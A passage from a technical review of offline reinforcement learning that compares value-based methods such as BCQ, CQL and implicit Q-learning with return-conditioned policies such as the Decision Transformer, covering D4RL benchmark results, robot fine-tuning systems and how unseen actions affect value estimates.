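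For continuous actions, BCQ trains a generative model on the recorded actions and uses it to propose candidates for each state. Another network adjusts each candidate within a small range, and BCQ picks the one with the highest Q value. The candidates should resemble recorded actions, but some may not, so BCQ also trains two Q networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets. If the networks gave C values of 15 and 3, the target would use 3 and C would do no harm, but taking the lower estimate wouldn't help if both gave 15.

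Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead of the list of candidates. Its usual form adds this penalty to the Q-learning loss for each state:

$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

The first term grows mainly with the largest Q value, whichever action it belongs to, and the second favors high values for recorded actions. With values of 4, 10 and 15 for A, B and C, the first term lowers C's value almost exclusively. No recorded reward counteracts this, so C's value keeps falling until it has little effect on the first term.

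The penalty also distorts the values of the recorded actions. With $\alpha = 1$ and half the squared error as the rest of the loss, B's value settles at about 7.3 instead of 10, and A's at about 4.9 instead of 4, once C's value is too low to matter. B still ranks above A, but the penalty has lowered the value of the rare good action and raised that of the common mediocre one. A larger $\alpha$ would distort both values more.

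CQL therefore has to evaluate unseen actions to lower their values. It scored 698.5 on the walking robots and 303.6 on AntMaze in the comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, so a method that evaluates unseen actions can still do well if it keeps their values low.

### What it costs to stay with recorded actions

A learner can also be too careful. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separated value learning from policy extraction, the step that turns values into a policy, in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They trained value functions with methods that use only recorded actions, including SARSA and implicit Q-learning, and then extracted policies from the same values in several ways. The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

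The two most relevant extraction methods here are advantage-weighted regression and DDPG+BC. DDPG+BC moves the policy's own action towards higher Q values and adds a cloning term to keep it near the recorded actions, so it relies on Q values for actions that may not be in the data. It did as well as or better than advantage-weighted regression in 15 of 16 settings. With implicit Q-learning's values on exploratory data from a simulated walker, DDPG+BC scored 191 and advantage-weighted regression scored 99. The exception was a robot-arm task with camera images, where DDPG+BC scored 20 and advantage-weighted regression scored 23.

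Park and colleagues give three reasons. The first concerns the range of actions. Weighted cloning produces actions between the recorded ones, whereas DDPG+BC can follow a rising Q value slightly past the edge. If the recorded motor forces run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the best force is 0.9, cloning can't reach it. (Staying between recorded actions is no guarantee of safety either, as the robot that steered into the obstacle showed.)

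Weighted cloning also wastes data. A transition with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$, so a few examples dominate training and the policy overfits them. On a dataset of 100,000 transitions, a large $\beta$ caused severe overfitting.

Finally, every weight is positive, so training raises the probability of every recorded action, even bad ones. If each state has only one recorded action, no other recorded action competes with it for probability, so a flexible network can fit every recorded action regardless of its weight, which is ordinary behaviour cloning.

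These findings show that evaluating a nearby unseen action once, after value training, usually helps. The value functions in the study never learned from unseen actions, so the findings don't show that using such actions in value training is harmless.

In the same study, Park and colleagues took policies trained with implicit Q-learning, continued training them online, and compared their actions with those of expert policies. In many of the six tasks, the policies became more accurate on the states they visited but no more accurate on states from the dataset. Offline training may already have come close to what it could achieve on familiar states. While the policy was running, moving each action slightly in the direction that raised its Q value also often improved the results.

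Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, asked how far a policy should move from the data. Their "step" is one penalised policy update against Q values, not a full round of evaluating the behaviour policy and improving on it. They started from TD3+BC, which trains a policy to maximise Q minus a penalty on its distance from the recorded action. Weakening the penalty lets the policy move further, eventually to actions whose Q values are unreliable.

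Their alternative divides the same total movement among several policies. The first stays near the recorded actions, each later one stays near the policy before it, and only the last is used. On nine D4RL datasets, a chain of four policies averaged 79.9 over intermediate amounts of movement, while TD3+BC averaged 41.9. Those amounts were beyond TD3+BC's best setting, so the gain over a well-tuned TD3+BC is smaller. With little movement, the chain averaged 69.1 and TD3+BC averaged 66.6. With a lot of movement, both methods did badly.

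The improvement more likely came from giving the first and final policies different roles than from anchoring each policy to the one before. Only the first policy supplies actions for the Q function's targets, and it stayed closer to the recorded actions than TD3+BC's policy did, while the final policy moved further away. In a control, Choi and colleagues anchored all the later policies to the first one, and this did slightly better on average. The results were mixed when the Q values came from implicit Q-learning. On expert data from Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single weighted-cloning policy did well at one setting where longer chains collapsed.

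### Two robot systems

Two recent robot projects differ in which values they learn. Both fine-tune large vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Neither is purely offline, because the robots collect new episodes between rounds of training and people step in to correct mistakes.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, with a method called RECAP. Every step has a reward of −1 until the task ends, and a failure adds a large penalty, so the return mostly measures how quickly the robot succeeded. A V function, which does not take the action as input, learns to predict the realised return from the images and the instruction, without bootstrapping.

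RECAP then computes an advantage for each recorded action. During fine-tuning, this is the sum of the next 50 recorded rewards, plus V at the state 50 steps later, minus V at the current state. A threshold turns the advantage into a positive or negative label, and usually marks about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts as positive. Human corrections always count as positive. The model trains on all the actions, with the label as extra text, and is given the positive label when it runs. This is return conditioning with an advantage in place of the return, as in ACT, and it never evaluates an unseen action.

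It also has the limits of a single improvement step. With seven A's and one B, and V measured over whole episodes, the start state is worth 4.83. Stopping has an advantage of 0.17, and going on to take B has an advantage of 5.17. Both get the same positive label, and there are four stops for every B, so the policy stops 80 per cent of the time. In the next round, though, it always takes B when it goes on, so the new episodes raise the value of going on.

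Amin and colleagues call this estimator less optimal than a Q function learned off-policy, but simple and "highly reliable". Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. Human corrections and fresh data contributed to these gains, so they don't show how much the value function helped. For folding T-shirts and shorts, with the same data and the same V function, advantage-weighted regression produced much slower policies than the labels did.

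*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the V function describes a mixture of behavior that no longer exists, because the data contains old versions of the policy, human operators and recoveries after mistakes. If the seven A's in the example came from old policies and the current policy always takes B, the average return would value going on at 4.75, although the current policy would earn 10.

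ALOE's Q function scores a sequence of 50 actions. Its target adds 50 recorded rewards to the value of the next 50 actions, which ALOE samples from the current policy. Those sampled actions may be unseen, a risk that RECAP avoids. To limit this risk, ALOE trains two or more Q functions and uses the lowest value when it updates the policy. It updates the policy by weighted cloning of recorded actions, with a cap on the weights. ALOE thus uses possibly unseen actions to learn values but recorded actions to learn the policy, which is the opposite of what Park and colleagues recommend.

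The success rates below come from 60 trials per task.

| Task | ALOE | Weighted cloning with V from returns | RECAP | Cloning successes and corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assemble phone package | 95% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Pack phone | 80% | 65% | not tested | 43% |
| Fold laundry | 59% | 52% | not tested | 43% |
| Sort products | 87% | 80% | not tested | 82% |

The margins are clear for the two phone tasks, but the gap for sorting is about the size of the statistical error. The RECAP figure comes from a re-implementation by Yang and colleagues, tested on one task with a different base model. It scored below weighted cloning, whereas Amin and colleagues found the reverse, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well RECAP works as its developers run it.

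Taking the lower of two Q values seems to matter. On objects that never appeared in training, it gave a 70 per cent success rate, compared with 45 per cent for taking their average. The robot's continued practice probably matters too, because new episodes can correct Q values that are too high. ALOE's results are therefore weak evidence that sampled actions are safe to use in targets when the dataset never grows.

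### What each method evaluates outside the data

Any of these policies may meet unfamiliar states in use, so the table covers only actions and requested returns.

| Method | While learning values | While learning the policy or choosing actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Q of every action, in the targets | Q of every action |
| Gulcehre and colleagues' method | Q of every action, only to push it down | Q of every action |
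| One step with the divergence penalty | nothing | Q of actions the policy samples |
| One step with weighted cloning | nothing | nothing |
| Implicit Q-learning with weighted cloning | nothing | nothing |
| Implicit Q-learning with DDPG+BC | nothing | Q of the policy's own actions |
| BCQ | Q of generated actions, in the targets | Q of generated actions |
| CQL | Q of unseen actions, in the targets and to push them down | Q of the policy's own actions |
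| Choi and colleagues' chain, from TD3+BC | Q of the first policy's actions, in the targets | Q of each policy's own actions |
| RECAP | nothing | nothing |
| ALOE | Q of sampled action sequences, in the targets | Q of sampled action sequences, as a baseline for the weights |
| Return-conditioned policy | no value function | a requested return that the data may not contain |

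## Benchmark comparisons and what they test

Most comparisons of return conditioning with value learning use the D4RL datasets and report one number for each, the return that the finished policy earns. A value-based policy may earn a low return because it chose unseen actions with falsely high values, because its training failed to carry a late reward back through a long episode, or because the researchers tuned it badly.

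### What D4RL contains

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides datasets meant to resemble real records, because earlier studies mostly used data from partly trained agents. Each task has a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, and a simulator for testing the finished policy. Real records would be more realistic, but a new policy takes actions that they lack, so the only reliable way to score it is to run it in the simulator.

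| Dataset | Where the data comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Random | an untrained policy |
| Medium | one policy whose training stopped early, at about a third of an expert's score |
| Medium-replay | everything the agent did in training until it reached the medium level |
| Medium-expert | equal parts of expert data and data from a weaker policy |
| Human (a simulated hand) | 25 human demonstrations per task |
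| Cloned (a simulated hand) | half demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them |
| AntMaze, "play" and "diverse" | a four-legged robot walking between hand-picked or random places |

Fu and colleagues warn that narrow datasets can make value learning diverge. If unseen actions determine the benchmark results, value-based methods should struggle most on datasets built from a few demonstrations or a single policy, and least on medium-replay data, which mixes many policies.

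D4RL's scores come from this formula:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

In the twelve-episode problem, a policy that chooses uniformly at random earns 4.83 and the best policy earns 10. On a scale where these returns are 0 and 100, behaviour cloning's return of 5.33 scores 9.7, and the greedy policy, which takes C and earns 0, scores −93.5. Published tables usually average such scores across datasets, so a collapse on one dataset out of nine can lower a method's average by about 11 points.

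### Three datasets behind a ten-point lead

On nine datasets from three simulated walking robots, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 63.9 for CQL. (Rawat sets the 74.7 against 54.2, but that lower average includes a tenth to twelfth dataset from an arm-reaching task, on which the Decision Transformer also did worse.)

Chen and colleagues took the CQL scores from the original CQL paper. They reran behaviour cloning because they found its published scores weak, but they did not rerun CQL on the robot tasks.

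The whole lead comes from three datasets. Two years later, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) reran both methods in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, using a newer public implementation of CQL.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer, 2021 | CQL, 2021 | Decision Transformer, 2023 | CQL, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 86.8 | 62.4 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
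| Hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 48.6 | 89.2 | 101.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.6 | 26.7 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| Average of the other six | 72.8 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| Average of all nine | 74.7 | 63.9 | 77.5 | 83.6 |

CQL gained almost 20 points and the Decision Transformer about 3, which turned the Decision Transformer's lead of 10.8 into a deficit of 6.1. Code, settings and perhaps dataset versions all changed, so it is unclear which mattered most. But the 2021 gap was not good evidence about unseen actions. Two of the three datasets are medium-replay, where unseen actions should cause the least trouble, and CQL later did well on them without any change to its basic idea.

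Chen and colleagues also compared the Decision Transformer with behaviour cloning trained on only the top 10 per cent of trajectories by return. Over eight medium and medium-replay datasets, this filtered cloning averaged 56.7 and CQL averaged 43.5. The paper reports an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although its eight printed scores average 54.9. Neither cloning nor return conditioning estimates values, so their similar scores suggest that the Decision Transformer gained mostly by picking out good trajectories.

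The Atari dataset held 500,000 transitions, 1 per cent of an online learner's history, and scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100. A policy cloned from the top 10 per cent of the data scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 106.1. A tenth of such a small dataset is probably too little to learn from, and the weaker episodes still contain information about how the game works.

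CQL's Atari scores were also copied from earlier work. The Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL on Breakout (267.5, with a standard deviation of 97.5, against 211.1) and Seaquest (2.5 against 1.7), slightly lower on Pong, and far lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). The data came from a learner whose policy kept changing, so it probably had few gaps, which gave a value-based method more to gain from combining parts of different trajectories.

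### Rewards that arrive at the end

The Decision Transformer's clearest wins in 2021 came on tasks with late rewards. In Key-to-Door, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key.

Chen and colleagues trained agents on episodes of random actions, which succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. With 10,000 episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, behavioural cloning on only the successful episodes 95.1 per cent, and CQL 13.3 per cent.

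Random behaviour tries every action in every room, so missing actions can't be the main reason for CQL's failure. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier action earned a reward. CQL has to carry the reward back step by step, whereas the return label at the step where the agent picked up the key already includes that reward.

A second test used three Hopper datasets with all the reward moved to the last step of each episode. CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0 on the medium-expert data, from 58.0 to 5.2 on medium and from 48.6 to 2.0 on medium-replay. The Decision Transformer kept nearly all of its performance, scoring 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5 on the same three datasets, in that order.

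The change leaves the states and actions in these datasets the same, so the same actions remain unseen. It moves the reward to the end of the episode, so a value function must propagate it back through more steps. As Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge, the change may also break the assumption that the current state and action determine the reward. Two episodes can end with the same action in the same state and receive different final rewards, because each final reward includes everything the robot earned earlier. A value function that takes only the current state as input must average the two.

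Even this result depends on who ran CQL. With delayed rewards, Bhargava and colleagues' version scored 42.4, 73.9 and 83.1 on the same three Hopper datasets, against 110.3, 69.8 and 82.2 for the Decision Transformer, so the two methods were about level on the last two. CQL still did badly on the other robots, and its average over all nine datasets fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's went from 77.5 to 76.6.

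Maze2D also has a sparse-reward version, in which the reward does depend only on the current situation. CQL scored 19.9 on it and the Decision Transformer scored 6.7. The task requires stitching, so sparse rewards alone don't guarantee that return conditioning will score higher.

### A plain network instead of a transformer

A transformer's results might come from its size or its memory of earlier steps. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) tested this in *RvS* with a plain two-layer network that takes no earlier steps as input. It was competitive with transformers and value-based methods in all four groups of tasks they tried. It needed careful tuning, and the best networks were usually larger than those common in online learning, probably because one network has to represent both good and bad behaviour.

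The paper reports two sets of CQL scores, the published ones and those from a best attempt to reproduce them with the original code. Few comparisons at the time reported both, which lets readers see how much a result depends on the baseline.

RvS did worse than value-based methods on random data. This fits the theory of both approaches, because random behaviour covers many actions but almost never earns a high return.

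RvS beat every value-based method in the study on AntMaze, whose tasks require stitching. But for these mazes Emmons and colleagues gave the policy the location of the goal instead of a target return, so the result provides little evidence about whether conditioning on returns can solve a maze. Giving the policy the goal assumes that the user knows how the reward works, whereas the value-based methods had only recorded rewards. The study also left out implicit Q-learning.

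A smaller experiment by Emmons and colleagues is closer to the problem of unseen actions. On tasks with few action dimensions, they replaced the usual bell-curve output with probabilities over a grid of actions. The grid did as well or better on all of these tasks. They credit its greater flexibility, which would include the ability to pick from one of two groups of recorded actions instead of choosing an action between the groups.

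### Mazes and twenty-five pen demonstrations

In the 2022 paper that contains the point-mass tests, Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared six methods on nine D4RL datasets. They tried four settings for each method and reported the best.

Value-based methods won on most of these tasks. Their margin was wide on the larger AntMaze tasks, where return-conditioned methods could fail completely. Handling unseen actions more carefully would not have helped there, because good complete trajectories were too rare to condition on.

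The pen-human dataset was the exception. It holds 25 human demonstrations of twirling a pen with a simulated 24-joint hand, so it lacks nearly all possible hand movements. TD3+BC, which can rely on Q values of unseen actions during training, was highly unstable. Implicit Q-learning was steadier and roughly matched the return-conditioned methods, though the Decision Transformer beat it.

Value-based methods recovered on the pen-expert dataset, which has 5,000 trajectories. Of all the benchmark results, this pattern is the closest to what extrapolation error would produce, but the evidence is indirect. The larger dataset also comes from a better and more consistent source, and the researchers measured only returns, so they couldn't check whether false value estimates were responsible.

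### Varying one property at a time

Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning, with five training runs for each result. They looked beyond average scores by changing the data, the task and the environment in turn.

One experiment trained both methods on only the best trajectories and gradually added worse ones. CQL peaked with about the top 5 per cent of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20 per cent. Adding lower-return data sometimes hurt CQL but never hurt the Decision Transformer. The small set of similar, near-expert trajectories on which CQL peaked should have been its worst case if unseen actions were its main weakness, so the result suggests that its penalty was working.

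In another test, the datasets were doubled in size by adding random behaviour, which fills in missing actions. On average, CQL and the Decision Transformer lost less than 10 per cent of their scores, and behaviour cloning lost the most. CQL's individual results varied widely. With human demonstrations of robot-arm tasks, its score nearly doubled for moving a can but fell sharply for lifting a cube. Better coverage explains the gain, but not the drop.

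The robot-arm tasks also isolate the effect of the return input. Besides the Decision Transformer, the researchers trained the same transformer without returns.

| Dataset | With returns | Without returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lift, machine-generated, late reward | 96.0 | 77.9 |
| Move a can, machine-generated, late reward | 92.8 | 48.7 |
| Lift, skilled human | 100 | 100 |
| Move a can, skilled human | 96.0 | 94.6 |

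The machine-generated data mixes successes and failures, which can be distinguished by their returns. A skilled person's demonstrations all have the same return, so the return label adds no information. Plain behavior cloning was the best method overall on human data.

The comparison on longer tasks used skilled human demonstrations of four tasks of increasing length. CQL's success rates were 92.7, 38.0, 5.3 and 0 per cent, and the Decision Transformer's were 100, 96.0, 53.3 and 1.3. Plain behaviour cloning did best on the longest task, at 29.3 per cent. Longer tasks make bootstrapping harder, but they also need harder manipulation here, and each dataset has only 200 demonstrations and a late reward. Any of these could have hurt CQL, and so could the actions that nobody demonstrated.

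The test of randomness has a different weakness. The researchers added noise to the agents' actions only after training, so the training data contained no lucky returns. With heavy noise and medium-replay data, CQL coped better than the Decision Transformer. This result shows how well each policy recovers from being knocked off course, but not whether a policy learns to imitate luck, which is the problem that Paster and colleagues raised.

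### Filtering the data and cloning the rest

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, questioned the Decision Transformer's remaining advantage, its performance on tasks where rewards come late. They kept the top 10 per cent of trajectories and trained a plain network to imitate them.

The columns below give averages over the nine walking-robot datasets.

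| Method | Chen and colleagues, full rewards | Bhargava and colleagues, full rewards | Bhargava and colleagues, late rewards | Omori and colleagues, late rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 75.4 |
| CQL | 63.9 | 83.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Plain cloning | 46.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Filtered cloning | not reported | not reported | not reported | 78.2 |

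Omori and colleagues report the same scores for CQL and plain cloning as Bhargava and colleagues, to the last printed digit and including the standard deviations. The scores almost certainly come from the same runs, so the second 40.8 does not independently confirm the first.

Filtered cloning scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets, but its average lead of 2.8 points is smaller than the typical standard deviation of about 6. Most of that lead comes from Hopper medium-replay, where filtered cloning scored 93.5 and the Decision Transformer 71.6. It is therefore safer to treat the two methods as tied, though filtered cloning used about half the parameters and a third of the training time.

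On the robot-arm tasks, a trajectory earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. By the Bayes formula, a policy with a target return of 1 should ideally choose each action as often as it occurs among the successes. Filtered cloning, which imitates only the successes, gives the same policy, so a tie between the two methods is unsurprising. Omori and colleagues found success rates of 89 per cent for filtered cloning and 86 per cent for the Decision Transformer. Only 244 of the 1,500 cube-lifting trajectories had succeeded.

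They also trained a Decision Transformer on only the filtered data. It averaged 72.9 on the walking robots, slightly below the version trained on all the data, so the low-return trajectories may have helped a little.

None of these methods estimates the value of unseen actions, so the comparison can't show the benefit of avoiding such estimates. It does show that return labels are not the only easy way to avoid them.

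### Two recent comparisons

*A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) tests the algorithms on four D4RL datasets for Ant, a walking four-legged robot. With full rewards, implicit Q-learning had an average score of 110.6, CQL 105.4 and the Decision Transformer 97.2.

For the sparse version, the researchers gave a reward of 1 to the top quarter of trajectories and 0 to the rest. The average scores were 98.5 for the Decision Transformer, 96.9 for CQL and 83.3 for implicit Q-learning. The Decision Transformer was clearly ahead only on the medium-expert data, where it scored 120.6, compared with 90.2 on the same data with full rewards. It probably did better with less reward information because the researchers had already sorted the trajectories for it, so requesting a return of 1 amounted to requesting the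 top quarter.

In Rawat's 2026 pricing problem, a shop has 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods in which to sell them and a choice of ten prices. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, so each score is a percentage of the true optimum. The protected value-based methods scored 92.6 per cent (CQL), 92.0 (a version of BCQ) and 91.8 (a version of implicit Q-learning). Plain cloning and the return-conditioned methods all scored higher, at 96 to 97 per cent. The recorded prices were already near the best ones, so there was little to gain by departing from them.

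Rawat's variant of implicit Q-learning picks the price with the highest Q value out of all ten. This makes unseen prices candidates again in the final choice, which may have hurt its performance.

Fitted Q-iteration, which is essentially Q-learning on a fixed dataset with no safeguards, reached 24.7 per cent. Rawat attributes this to overestimated values for unseen prices, and the result for BCQ supports that explanation. When Rawat made the recorded prices almost random, BCQ's rule for excluding rare prices no longer excluded any, and its score fell to 25.6 per cent. But fitted Q-iteration scored between 17 and 27 per cent however varied the recorded prices were, so part of its failure may come from unstable training, as Rawat deliberately gave it no target network. Missing prices could also have contributed even when the recorded prices were varied, since 10,000 recorded steps can't cover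 the 24,800 combinations of state and price.

### What a direct test would measure

In all these comparisons, researchers inferred the effect of unseen actions from returns. Fujimoto and colleagues compared a critic's values with the returns the policy earned, but only for recorded actions. A direct test would make that comparison for actions missing from the dataset. It would also record how often the trained policy takes such actions and what return it achieves. A return-conditioned policy has no value estimates to check, but the other two measurements still apply.

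Rawat comes closest to testing unseen actions, using a small problem in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. The log has forty records of each combination of mileage and action, except that it has none of replacing the engine at high mileage. That is the best action at high mileage, with a true value of 4.31, but fitted Q-iteration estimates its value as 0 and CQL as −2.78.

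Here the errors are underestimates. Both methods assign a value of 2.00 to keeping a high-mileage engine. Replacement never has the highest estimated value, so the learned values describe a policy that never replaces the engine. At low mileage that policy is worth about 3.45, while the best policy is worth 5.35. A return-conditioned policy would do no better, because the data contain no replacements for it to imitate.

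If the network had wrongly valued the replacement at 15, the policy would have replaced the engine and been optimal. In the twelve-episode problem, the same false value for C led to the worst possible return. Value error alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a policy will do well, so a test needs to measure both value error and the achieved return.

Researchers already have most of what they need for such a test. *Minari* (2026) describes a public library of 338 offline datasets, 31 of them from D4RL, with the scripts that generated them. Researchers could use these scripts to produce variants of a dataset with different behaviour policies, removing one type of action or adding it back while keeping the dataset's returns about the same. They could then measure how much each method's value errors and returns change.
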